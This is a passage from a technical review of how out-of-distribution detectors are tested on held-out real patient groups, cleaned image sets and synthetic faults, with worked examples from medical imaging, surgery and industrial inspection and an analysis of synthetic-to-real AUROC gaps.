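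### Choosing patients instead of designing faults

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, use expert knowledge to select real patients. They start from the inclusion and exclusion criteria that medical researchers write to decide whose records to analyse. The excluded patients are often still in the database, and an expert has already decided that they don't belong with the rest. The method covers three kinds of group:

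| Group | Examples | Source of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fixed criteria | patients of an excluded age | excluded records |
| Outside criteria that change during a stay | patients on a ventilator, or still far from discharge | excluded records, including other days of the same stays |
| New or rare disease | COVID-19 | excluded records, or patients withheld from training |

If the excluded records contain enough patients, one trained detector can score every group. Otherwise, the tester trains a new detector for each group, withholding that group from the training data. The engineer will usually want the withheld patients back in the training data before deployment, so the final detector will differ slightly from the one that passed the test.

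### Six detectors in an Amsterdam intensive-care unit

Zadorozhny and colleagues tested detectors this way on records from Amsterdam University Medical Centers. The data had 58,142 daily rows from 15,753 patients, and most of the tests used 56 features. The detectors were meant to protect a model that predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will die or be readmitted within seven days.

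They compared six detectors that learn what normal records look like without using the model's predictions. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each record, and the reconstruction error is its OOD score. A variational autoencoder does the same but adds randomness to the compressed version. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) is a simpler, linear density model. A normalizing flow learns a chain of reversible transformations that turn the data into a bell curve, so it can compute a density for any record. The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the data is around a record with how densely packed it is around the record's neighbours. DUE measures uncertainty by distance from the training data.

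In the first test, the in-distribution data were patients on their last day in intensive care, and the out-of-distribution data were patients on earlier days. AUROC rose with the number of days before discharge for every detector except DUE. The flow's AUROC was nearly perfect once patients were four to five days from discharge. This kind of test is useful because it gives real data a rough scale of shift severity, which usually only perturbations have.

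However, some of the rise in AUROC may come from the kind of patient who stays long, rather than from the time left before discharge. A patient ten days from discharge must have a long stay, while the records cover an average of only 3.7 days per patient. Comparing these patients' earlier days with their own last days would separate the two explanations.

The flow also detected patients on two drugs that support the heart and circulation, norepinephrine (774 patients) and enoximone (57 patients), with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. Most detectors also gave higher scores to patients on ventilators or blood-filtering machines, although no column directly recorded either treatment. Patients on ventilators may have been easy to detect because one column was tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, which staff normally read from the ventilator.

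Excluded groups can be very small. As expected, most detectors flagged patients who had died in the unit more easily than patients transferred to another hospital's intensive care. But only ten patients had died, four of whom had an autopsy. The flow did poorly on those four. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that the many categorical columns in that version of the data caused this, but four patients are too few to rule out chance.

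The test on a new disease used 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 140 with suspected COVID-19 from the same unit. The flow had an AUROC above 0.90 for both groups. The two autoencoders and PPCA had AUROCs above 0.70 for the confirmed patients.

These figures are encouraging, but the flow may have detected more than the disease. The public version of the Amsterdam records ends in 2016. If the training data were equally old, several years of changes to equipment and treatment also distinguished the COVID-19 patients from the training patients. The flow separated the suspected cases well too, although some of them presumably turned out not to have the disease. A tester could check for this effect by scoring patients from 2020 who had neither confirmed nor suspected COVID-19. If the detector also flags them, it is reacting partly to the year.

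### Checking which readings drive the score

Zadorozhny and colleagues propose another check using SHAP, which divides a score among the features. SHAP starts from the average score and assigns each feature the change its value makes, averaged over the possible orders of adding the features.

Suppose an OOD detector measures how many standard deviations a patient's heart rate and temperature are from their means, then squares the two distances and adds them to get a score. Suppose also that heart rate and temperature are independent. A patient whose heart rate is three standard deviations from the mean and whose temperature is one scores 9 + 1 = 10. Each squared distance averages 1, so the average score is 2. SHAP attributes 9 − 1 = 8 to heart rate and 1 − 1 = 0 to temperature, which add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average.

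A tester can check whether a detector flags inputs for the right reason by splitting a whole dataset on one feature. For example, the detector might train on patients with a heart rate below some limit and then score the patients above it. Much of each score should be attributed to heart rate. If it isn't, the detector may be flagging these patients for an unrelated reason. Correlated features can split the attribution between them, so a low share for heart rate is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove a fault.

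In a second version, clinicians look at the individual records with the highest scores. They see which features contributed most to each score and compare the values with those of other patients. They may also find that a test record assumed to be normal is actually abnormal.

The calculation took under two seconds per patient for the autoencoder and PPCA, 24 seconds for the flow and 68 seconds for the local outlier factor. Zadorozhny and colleagues published these times but not the features that drove the scores in Amsterdam, which would have helped explain the flow's scores for the COVID-19 patients.

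### Real photographs that were in-distribution all along

A real input can be a bad test input if it isn't OOD. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the samples, 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, were ID, as were 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs. Only two of the test sets had less than 5% ID images.

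Some of these errors came from overlapping categories, such as hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Others occurred because it is hard to keep all 1,000 ImageNet classes out of individual photographs. For example, a zebra appeared in a collection of striped textures, and a plate appeared next to a table knife.

Contamination of an OOD test set with in-distribution objects lowers the scores of good models most. One photograph showed a flying fox, which is OOD, with oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class. A Vision Transformer confidently recognized the oranges, so the evaluation counted a miss. An older network, ResNet-50, classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so the evaluation counted a successful detection.

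A short calculation shows how far this can distort a comparison. Let p be the share of ID images in the supposed OOD set, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and m its true miss rate on the rest. Then

measured miss rate = p · a + (1 − p) · m

In Species, a proportion p = 0.57 of the images labelled OOD contain ID objects. With that proportion, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images and no OOD images would have a measured miss rate of 54%. A poor detector that overlooks the ID objects in half of the mislabelled images and misses 30% of the real OOD images would have a measured miss rate of 41%, so it would appear better by 13 percentage points.

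In the actual audit, removing the ID images from the Species sample reduced the miss rate by 25.6% for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance, both with the same transformer. The contamination had therefore made the advantage of Mahalanobis distance, the better detector, look smaller than it was. For one strong detector, over 85% of the Species images it appeared to miss contained an ID object.

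### How people chose 5,879 clean images

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that no automatic filter could fix the problem, because a filter that recognized every difficult case would itself be the detector researchers are trying to build. They therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand.

They first chose candidate categories, mostly from Species, and checked each against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia. They excluded even Sumatran orangutans because the word "orangutan" covers them, although ImageNet's orangutan class also lists the scientific name of the Bornean species. They could keep northern elephant seals because these are not sea lions, which are an ImageNet class.

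They then inspected every image themselves and removed those in which an ID object was even partly visible, those they couldn't decide on, and those that didn't show the intended subject, such as photographs of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images in 64 categories.

To help them remember 1,000 classes, the reviewers saw a transformer's five best guesses beside each image. This may have made them more likely to catch ID objects that this transformer recognized than ones that only another model would recognize. Any remaining contamination could then slightly favour detectors built on similar transformers.

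The clean images show how subtle real OOD inputs can be. The best detector in the study, a pretrained transformer with Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of doughnuts. The classifiers tended to label the seals as sea lions and the doughnuts as bagels. Most of the seals were still recognizable, since a transformer trained on a longer list of classes labelled 92% of them as fur seals.

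Many networks first train on a larger collection, so a category missing from the final training set may still have appeared in pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining helped more with the NINCO categories that overlapped with the larger collection than with the others, and found no substantial difference. Testers using other data should repeat the check, particularly when the exact contents of the pretraining data are unknown.

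### Medical images from other patients and other machines

In medicine, the largest recent comparison of this kind is OpenMIBOOD (Gutbrod et al., 2025), which combines 14 datasets into three benchmarks, each with its own classifier. The first classifier sorts cells in tissue images into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else, and its near-OOD data comes from other types of cancer. The second identifies instruments in gallbladder operations, and its near-OOD data shows other instruments, mostly in other operations. The third distinguishes healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans, and its near-OOD data consists of CT scans and scans of brains with strokes or tumours.

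The held-out images also included some that differed from the training images only in how they were recorded, such as images of cells from the same cancer taken with a different scanner. The table gives AUROCs for five of the 24 detectors.

| Detector | Cells, same cancer, other scanner | Cells, other cancers | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 99.2% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
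| ViM | 59.7% | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 58.6% | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 58.0% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.4% | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |

The first column suggests why the first detector looks far better than the rest. This detector separates cells of the same cancer almost perfectly when only the scanner has changed. It measures distances partly in the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours. Gutbrod and colleagues found that it was almost perfect on a cancer from another species imaged elsewhere, but did much worse on a different human cancer imaged with the same scanner at the same institution as the training data.

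Real data can therefore contain artefacts similar to those in generated images. Abnormal cases often come from another hospital, and a detector can score well by recognizing that hospital's equipment. This is useful to engineers who want to catch new scanners, but the detector's average score could badly mislead those who want to catch unfamiliar tumours on their own hospital's scanner. As with generated images, the remedy is to include normal cases from the other source and check whether the detector flags them too.

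The results are also somewhat optimistic for anyone without abnormal data, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on a separate portion of the same near OOD datasets they used for testing. They also used OOD examples to fit the layer weights in the several-layer Mahalanobis detector.

The rankings also depended on the ID data. Detectors that use a network's features tended to do best on the medical images, while those that use its probabilities or logits did better on ImageNet. A hospital that chose a detector by its ranking on ordinary photographs would probably get a poor one for its scans.

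### Failures of a liver model already in use

A tester can avoid choosing abnormal categories by collecting ordinary cases and finding those on which the model fails. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, using a deployed model that outlines the liver on CT scans. They sampled scans from 400 patients in their own hospital's database and 100 patients whose scans came from 69 outside sites in seven countries. Two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher rated every outline on a five-point scale, and a majority vote decided whether it had failed.

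Here a scan counts as positive if the model fails to outline it correctly, whatever the cause, so an unusual scan that the model outlines correctly counts as negative. Whether the outline failed is arguably the better question for a clinician, but it differs from whether the scan was OOD. Common causes of failure included an enlarged left lobe and large numbers of cysts or tumours.

The best of the six detectors compares the outlines that five versions of the network produce for the same scan. It measures how much of their surfaces lie within 2 mm of each other and flags the scan when that share is low. Its AUROC was 0.97 on the hospital's own scans and 1.00 on the outside scans, compared with 0.64 and 0.60 for maximum softmax probability and 0.55 and 0.37 for energy.

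With its threshold set on another 400 patients, the detector flagged every failed outline, but it also flagged 12% of the successful outlines from the hospital and 23% of those from outside. Because failures were rare, only about one in five flagged outlines in each group had failed. That might still be acceptable, since staff would recheck about 59 of the hospital's 400 scans instead of all of them.

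These results are based on 13 failures in the hospital's scans and five in the others, so the perfect scores are less certain than they look. Finding those 18 failures took 1,500 individual ratings. The labels also depended heavily on who gave them. A single radiologist judged 13% of the outlines in the threshold-setting group to be failures, whereas the majority vote found 3% in the hospital's test group. That radiologist's ratings alone would have put the test group's failure rate at 10%, so much of the difference came from switching from one radiologist to a majority vote.

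### Skin diseases that a classifier does not know

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for a skin classifier in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*. The classifier learned to recognize four diagnoses from two collections with 11,259 images in total. For the OOD test, the researchers compared its ordinary test images with 362 cases of other diagnoses from a separate collection of clinical photographs.

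Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.502, the entropy of the class probabilities 0.515, and energy 0.599. All three had an FPR95 of about 97%, slightly worse than the 95% that random scores would give under either definition of that metric. Average precision ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, compared with about 0.24 for random scores, since roughly a quarter of the test images were OOD.

The photographs differed from most of the training images in both diagnosis and how they were taken, which should have made them easier to detect. The three scores detected neither difference. All three depend on the classifier's outputs, and such scores also performed poorly on the medical images in OpenMIBOOD and on the liver scans. Shakir and colleagues did not report a distance score on the network's features, so their result doesn't show that the unknown diagnoses are undetectable. They also audited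 only one of their five trained copies of the model.

### Is a held-out group just another guess?

People who prefer synthetic inputs can object that held-out groups are also stand-ins for the unknown. Testers hold out groups that the database labels and that contain enough patients, but the next unfamiliar group may meet neither condition. For example, nobody held out COVID-19 before 2020. Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes some knowledge of which groups a detector should flag. Bitterwolf and colleagues say they did not choose their categories at random because nobody can randomly sample everything a classifier might meet.

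Holding out real inputs removes only some of the guesswork from testing a detector. A tester who holds out patients with kidney failure still has to guess that future out-of-distribution inputs will resemble kidney failure. If she simulated a disease instead, she would also have to guess how it changes 56 readings at once. With kidney failure, the patients' records already contain that information.

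An evaluator who has to guess which unfamiliar inputs will appear in use can also test how much the guess matters, by holding out several groups and treating some of them as unforeseen. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this with chest X-rays in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*. They trained a classifier on ten lung and heart findings and held out four others, including enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs. They tuned each detector on one held-out finding and tested it on the other three, so the test conditions were new to the detector, as they would be in use. They repeated this with different random choices.

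No detector was reliably more accurate than guessing on the held-out findings, though many did well on unrelated pictures and X-rays taken from the wrong angle. The held-out findings came from the same collection as the training images, so the detectors could not rely on image differences caused by another hospital's equipment. That may be one reason the results were so much worse than the best ones in OpenMIBOOD. Another may be that OpenMIBOOD included methods from five more years of research. Cao and colleagues also found that the gap between the leading detectors narrowed quickly when they tuned on more OOD datasets, which suggests that a ranking based on one held-out group could easily change.

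A tester should hold out as many groups as the data allow and report results for each one separately, as Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend for the categories in NINCO. If a detector does well on nine groups and fails on the tenth, the tester has some idea of how often it might fail on a new group, as long as future groups are about as unusual as the old ones.

Holding out groups of patients, however many, does not test a detector against some dangers. A database recorded by working monitors contains many unusual patients, but it may contain no example of the way the next monitor will fail. Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge that corrupted readings, which their tests do not cover, are also clinically relevant. A tester who has no recordings of such faults still has to simulate them.

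## Whether scores on synthetic inputs carry over to real ones

A tester who simulates faults ends up with an AUROC or an average precision (AP) for the simulated faults. That number is useful only if real faults would produce a similar one. The synthetic-to-real gap is the difference between the two:

gap = AUROC on synthetic inputs − AUROC on real inputs

If a detector's AUROC is higher on synthetic OOD inputs than on real ones, the synthetic test was too optimistic. Both AUROCs need the same detector and ID inputs, so that only the OOD inputs differ. Comparing APs also requires the same proportion of OOD inputs in both tests.

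For each OOD input x, let u(x) be the share of ID inputs that score lower than x, with ties counting half. AUROC is the mean of u(x) over the OOD inputs, so the gap between synthetic and real AUROC is the mean for the synthetic inputs minus the mean for the real ones. The gap can therefore be zero even if the synthetic inputs look nothing like the real ones, as long as both rank equally high against the ID inputs on average, and it can be large even if they look almost the same.

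### A distance sensor for eye surgery

Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues (2023) tested the same detectors on synthetic and real faults in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*. Their robot holds an injection needle close to the retina. A light probe in the needle records about 700 one-dimensional depth images per second. A neural network finds the surface of the retina in each image to estimate the needle's distance from it, and a wrong estimate could injure the eye.

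The recordings came from the eyes of four pigs, three for training and one for evaluation. The detectors scored scans of ten consecutive depth images. The main detector, MahaAD, passes each scan through a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of 334 clean scans at each of nine stages of the network. A scan's OOD score is the sum of its Mahalanobis distances from the nine Gaussians.

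The main competing method was a classifier trained to separate clean scans from perturbed ones. Jungo and colleagues trained it on only four of the eight perturbations they used for testing.

| Perturbation | Change to the scan | In the classifier's training? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 | yes |
| Smoothing | apply a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 | yes |
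| Intensity | raise or lower brightness by 25 to 50 | yes |
| Shift | move some depth images up or down by 25 to 100 pixels | yes |
| Contrast | multiply contrast by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2, 3 or 4 | no |
| Stripes | replace one or two depth images with a constant brightness of 100 to 200 | no |
| Rectangle | cover 15 to 30 pixels of 6 to 10 depth images with a constant brightness of 100 to 200 | no |
| Zoom | magnify each depth image by 1.5 to 1.75 | no |

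The synthetic test used 2,000 scans with manually marked retinal surfaces. Jungo and colleagues corrupted a share p of them, from none to 90%, with all eight perturbations equally likely. They then rejected the share p with the highest OOD scores and measured the average distance error on the rest. At p = 20%, for example, they corrupted 400 scans and rejected 400, and a perfect detector would have rejected exactly the corrupted ones. Because the test uses p to set the number of rejections, and a surgeon would not know p in advance, it measures how well a detector ranks scans and does not test a threshold.

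With MahaAD, the distance error stayed almost constant however many scans were corrupt, and the classifier did equally well. Four other scores left a larger error than rejecting nothing: a normalizing flow, the distance network's own uncertainty, a Mahalanobis distance on the raw signal, and the signal-to-noise ratio, which is a scan's mean brightness divided by its standard deviation. Rejecting scans at random leaves the average error unchanged, so rejecting by these scores was worse than chance.

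The classifier did worse on the four perturbations it had not seen in training. MahaAD had higher AUROCs on these, most clearly for rectangle and zoom.

Finally, Jungo and colleagues picked out 258 real abnormal scans and 258 normal ones by hand. Nobody could mark the retina on the abnormal scans, so this test used AUROC and AP instead of the distance error. MahaAD was again the best, and the classifier was much worse. The classifier's earlier result had been too optimistic, as they had suspected.

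The signal-to-noise ratio, however, did better on the real scans than on the synthetic ones. Jungo and colleagues think this is probably because of how they selected the scans. People looking for abnormal scans tend to notice those with odd overall brightness or noise, which is what the ratio measures.

The two tests used different metrics, so they don't give an exact gap for either detector. But they show that the same synthetic test overestimated one detector's performance and underestimated the other's.

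### The gap can have either sign

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, provide enough results to calculate gaps. Their ID data were chest CT scans with lung nodules and brain MRI scans with a benign tumour called vestibular schwannoma. They tested detectors on seven real shifts, such as other scanners, diseases and parts of the body, and on six synthetic ones. Averaging their AUROCs over the shifts of each kind gives:

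| Detector | CT, synthetic | CT, real | MRI, synthetic | MRI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness histogram | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Singular values of features | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| MOOD-1 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement of five networks | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Entropy of one network | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The first two detectors measure how far a scan is from the nearest training scan, one using a brightness histogram and the other a summary of the network's features. MOOD-1 is a network trained to find artificial anomalies in scans. Its AUROC on synthetic inputs is 0.14 higher than on real ones for CT and 0.34 lower for MRI, so subtracting a fixed amount from synthetic results would not correct them.

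The entropy score fails on real MRI scans partly because of its design. It measures uncertainty only inside the region that the network marks as tumour, and Vasiliuk and colleagues set it to zero if the network marks nothing. The network often correctly marks nothing in a healthy brain, so the scan gets the score of a completely normal input. The score's AUROC on healthy brains was 0.15. None of the synthetic shifts was meant to remove the tumour, so they were very unlikely to reveal this problem.

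The synthetic shifts here did not imitate the real ones. There is no reason to expect a detector's score on simulated patient motion to predict how well it detects a different kind of tumour, but readers may make that kind of inference when a paper reports one average over synthetic faults. The real MRI shifts were also unusually easy to detect, and three of the nine detectors reached an AUROC of 1.0 on all of them. The healthy scans, for instance, came from different scanners and had no contrast agent.

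### Anomalies that are good for training and bad for testing

A detector can score almost perfectly on synthetic anomalies and poorly on real ones. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate normal data from a mixture of one known type of anomaly and many synthetic anomalies, which they made by drawing random values across the whole range of every feature. Average precision was usually perfect on validation data, which included these synthetic anomalies, but was sometimes low on unknown types of anomaly.

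On the network attack data, the average precision (AP) was 0.79 for attacks that overload a server and 0.65 for probes that search for weaknesses. Random scores would have had APs of 0.43 and 0.20. A lower prevalence of anomalies can't explain the drop from a perfect AP, because a detector that ranks every anomaly above every normal input has an AP of 1 at any prevalence.

When there are many features, random values are easy to detect because they rarely land near normal data. Suppose normal values stay within half of the possible range for each of 20 features. A random point falls inside that region with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. Real attacks can be much closer to normal data, since most of their features may be ordinary.

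Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic anomalies do not represent unknown ones. They are meant to teach the classifier that regions without data are abnormal. Adding one synthetic anomaly for every thousand real training points raised average precision from 0.35 to 0.74 on one kind of attack and from 0.18 to 0.65 on the other. Both initial scores were worse than random.

*Learning Feature Encoder with Synthetic Anomalies for Weakly Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes a similar point about networks of linked data. Its five types of synthetic anomaly occupied different regions of feature space from the real anomalies, but training on the synthetic ones still made the detector sensitive to perturbations in general. Success after training on synthetic anomalies is therefore little evidence that testing on them would accurately measure how well a detector finds real ones.

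### Faults of the wrong kind

A synthetic fault can differ from a real one of the same name. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic corruptions of street scenes with photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. They measured how accurately various models labelled each pixel, but did not test OOD detectors. Across models, average accuracy on the synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on the real photographs.

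The correlation between scores on synthetic and real inputs varied widely. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. Synthetic frost correlated better with real fog, at 0.68. Changes in brightness correlated poorly with night, at 0.27.

Scores on synthetic and real inputs can correlate perfectly and still differ. If every model lost exactly 20 points more in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation would be 1, but every synthetic score would be 20 points too high.

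Sensor data can have a similar mismatch. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) describes a check that separates anomalies in a single channel from changes in the relations between channels. The check was run on faults injected by two methods designed to change only the relations. It classified 99.2% of these faults as changing only the relations and the rest as both kinds. Labelled anomalies in eight real benchmarks almost never changed only the relations, so a tester who injected such faults would learn little about how a detector performs on those benchmarks. Running the same check on synthetic faults and on whatever real ones exist would reveal the mismatch.

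For images, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, compare synthetic and real defects by the changes they cause in a network's features. Let d_syn be the average change when a synthetic defect is added to a good image, and d_real the average features of real defects minus those of good images. The angle between the two is

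θ = arccos( d_syn · d_real / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖) )

An angle of 0° means synthetic and real defects change the features in the same direction, and 90° means the directions are unrelated. Wahyudi and colleagues also trained classifiers on synthetic defects alone and tested them on real defects, using a standard benchmark of manufactured goods and their own photographs of reusable shipping containers. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on 10% of the real defects.

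| Images | Angle, synthetic to real | Angle between two halves of the real defects | AUROC, synthetic training | AUROC, 10% of real defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark textures | 42° | 15° | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Benchmark objects | 65° | 37° | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Shipping containers | 73° | 23° | 0.70 | 0.88 |

A linear score that points along the synthetic change captures a fraction cos θ of the average real change, where θ is the angle between the two changes. This fraction is 74% for the textures but only 29% for the containers, so a detector could be very sensitive to the synthetic container defects and miss many real ones. Three groups of images are too few to establish a general rule, but an engineer with some real defects can calculate the angle before trusting a synthetic test. Comparing two halves of the real defects is important because, with few defects, the angle may be large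 by chance.

Detection results can depend on a detail as minor as the colour of a synthetic mark. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested whether detectors flagged pictures with them. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. A tester who drew only red marks would therefore overestimate how well the score detects black ones.

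This result is surprising because red ink looks more like the lesions and should be harder to detect. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes often lie along directions in which the training features vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score gives those directions little weight. To check that colour was responsible, they also recoloured real colour charts in some photographs while keeping their texture. Testers can check any property they had to choose arbitrarily in the same way, by changing only that property and scoring the input again.

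### Reweighting the types of fault

A synthetic test can imitate every type of fault perfectly and still have the wrong overall AUROC, because it contains them in the wrong proportions. Since AUROC is the mean of u(x), the AUROC over a mixture of types is the weighted mean of the AUROCs for each type:

AUROC = w₁ AUROC₁ + w₂ AUROC₂ + … + wₖ AUROCₖ

A detector's overall AUROC is the weighted average of its AUROCs on each type of OOD input, provided every type is compared with the same ID inputs. Each weight is that type's share of the OOD inputs. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.999 for disconnected sensors, 0.80 for drifting ones and 0.75 for delayed readings. Its overall AUROC is about 0.85 on a test with equal numbers of each, but about 0.785 in deployment if the shares there are 5%, 45% and 50%.

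A detector's score can differ greatly between types of synthetic fault. *IterMask3D* (2025) tested a detector that translates between kinds of brain MRI scan, and its AUROC was 100% for scans with added Gaussian noise but 45.9% for scans with a missing block in the middle. An equal mixture of the two faults would give an AUROC of 73%, and a mixture with nine missing-block scans for every noisy scan would give 51%.

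The miss rate at 95% acceptance follows the same weighted mean, because its threshold depends only on ID inputs. AP and the false alarm rate at 95% detection do not follow it, so the tester has to calculate the weighted detection rate at each threshold first and then derive each metric from those rates. If a hard type makes up 5% of the mixture, a detector can reach 95% detection without catching any faults of that type.

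Reweighting requires a realistic weight for each type of out-of-distribution input. Maintenance logs and incident reports can supply rough weights, but they leave out faults that nobody noticed, and detectors may miss those faults too. If a paper gives the AUROC for each type, readers can apply their own weights. As long as the list of types is complete, the overall AUROC will lie between the lowest and highest per-type values, whatever the weights.

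If the list of fault types is incomplete, the range of possible overall AUROCs gets wider. Suppose 20% of real faults belong to types nobody simulated, and the AUROC on the rest is 0.785. The missing types could have any AUROC from 0 to 1, so the overall value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.83. Changing the weights of the known types would not narrow that range.

### Faults that are too strong or too weak

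Vasiliuk and colleagues tested their synthetic shifts at five severity levels, which they chose by eye to range from barely noticeable to heavily distorted. Detection generally improved with severity, but the rate differed between detectors. The histogram detector already worked at the lowest level, while entropy and the other uncertainty scores only began to work at level three. The detector based on singular values improved almost linearly. Testing only at level five would hide most of these differences.

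Anthony and colleagues ran into the same problem with real images. They left out colour charts that covered 10% or more of the picture, because detectors found these easily whatever their colour.

Reweighting can correct for a difference in severity between synthetic and real faults if the tester has measured each level separately. In the lunar lander benchmark described earlier, the prediction-error detector had AUROCs of 0.608, 0.826 and 0.927 at severities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. If 70% of real faults were at the lowest level, 20% at the middle one and 10% at the highest, its AUROC would be about 0.68. An engineer who had tested only the highest level would have overestimated the AUROC by almost 0.25.

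To choose the weights, the engineer has to measure real faults on the same severity scale as the synthetic ones. This is possible if severity has a unit such as centimetres or seconds, but much harder if the levels were chosen by eye. If there are no real faults to measure, the engineer can still find the severity at which the model's predictions start to go wrong. Detection matters most from that point on, so the AUROC at those severities is more informative than an average over arbitrary levels.

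### Artefacts and familiar perturbations

Reweighting doesn't help when a detector reacts to traces of the editing process, because the AUROC for each type is then already wrong. The best test is the control described earlier, in which normal inputs go through the same process. Testers can also train a classifier to separate real inputs from synthetic ones, as *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) does for generated computer logs. If the classifier's AUROC on new examples is close to 0.5, it has found no systematic difference.

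A classifier trained to tell synthetic inputs from real ones should compare inputs that are both normal or that both have the same type of fault. Otherwise it can succeed just by recognizing the fault. A high AUROC for this classifier is harder to interpret than a low one, because the OOD detector may ignore the differences the classifier uses.

Standard measures of image quality cannot replace these tests. *ASBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for making synthetic defects, reports that some synthetic defects score high on image quality but lack the features a detector needs to learn.

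*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) warns that a detector trained on edited images might learn to detect blending seams. Its test set contained only real images, so any reliance on seams would already have lowered the reported AUROC. If the test images had been edited in the same way as the training images, that reliance would have raised it.

A detector can also gain an unfair advantage when its designers and its testers use similar perturbations. MOOD-1's designers trained it on scans with cut-and-pasted patches. One of the synthetic tests in Vasiliuk and colleagues' benchmark does similar local damage: it picks a random block of the scan and blurs it, adds noise to it or changes its contrast. At 95% acceptance, MOOD-1 missed only 11% of these damaged CT scans, while the next best detector missed 37%. But it missed 51% of scans of COVID-19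 patients and 73% of scans from other scanners. Vasiliuk and colleagues point out that no medical imaging process produces this kind of noise.

Keeping whole types of perturbation out of training, as recommended earlier, reveals this advantage. In the eye surgery study, the classifier did worse on the four unfamiliar perturbations, which suggested that it might fail on real scans. Jungo and colleagues could have learned this without collecting any real faults.

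### Normal data that is too clean

The ID inputs in a test can also make its scores differ from those in ordinary use. Researchers often choose these inputs for their quality, as Jungo and colleagues did when they picked 334 training scans in which the retina was easy to identify. Inputs in ordinary use are messier. Wahyudi and colleagues note, for example, that even good shipping containers are worn and discoloured because companies reuse them.

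Suppose OOD scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for the ID test inputs and 2 for faults. The AUROC is then 0.92. If the mean for normal inputs in use is 0.5 instead of 0, the AUROC falls to 0.86, although the faults haven't changed. A threshold set to flag 5% of normal inputs now flags 12.6%.

This is the easiest cause to check, because the engineer doesn't need any abnormal inputs. She can run the detector on 10,000 recent recordings and count the alarms. If she expected 500 and gets 1,260, nearly all of the 760 extra alarms are false, because faults occur in at most one recording in a thousand. She can then use recent recordings as the ID data to reset the threshold and repeat the synthetic test. This check would have been useful for the liver detector described earlier, which raised false alarms about twice as often on outside scans as on scans from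 its own hospital.

### Real faults that are too obvious

The AUROC measured on real faults can also be wrong. Suppose that 30% of real faults are obvious, with an AUROC of 0.98, and the rest are subtle, with an AUROC of 0.75. The true AUROC is then 0.82. But if people collect examples by looking for faults, 80% of the examples might be obvious, and the measured AUROC would be 0.93. A synthetic test that also gave 0.93 would seem accurate, even though it was 0.11 too high.

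Very simple scores can help identify this problem. If average brightness or a signal-to-noise ratio separates the real faults from normal inputs almost perfectly, the faults are obvious, and the tester should ask whether that is because of how people chose them. Vasiliuk and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any benchmark. Their histogram detector reached an AUROC of 1.0 on all three real MRI shifts, so a detector could find those shifts from changes in brightness without learning anything about anatomy.

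To find out whether real faults are usually that obvious, the tester can have people label every recording in a random sample, as in the liver study, instead of searching for striking examples. This takes more work and produces more borderline cases. Some of the abnormal scans that MahaAD missed had a retina-like structure, and Jungo and colleagues acknowledge that some people might consider them normal. Leaving such scans out would raise the AUROC, but a robot in an operating room would still have to deal with them.

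## Whether synthetic inputs can pick the best detector

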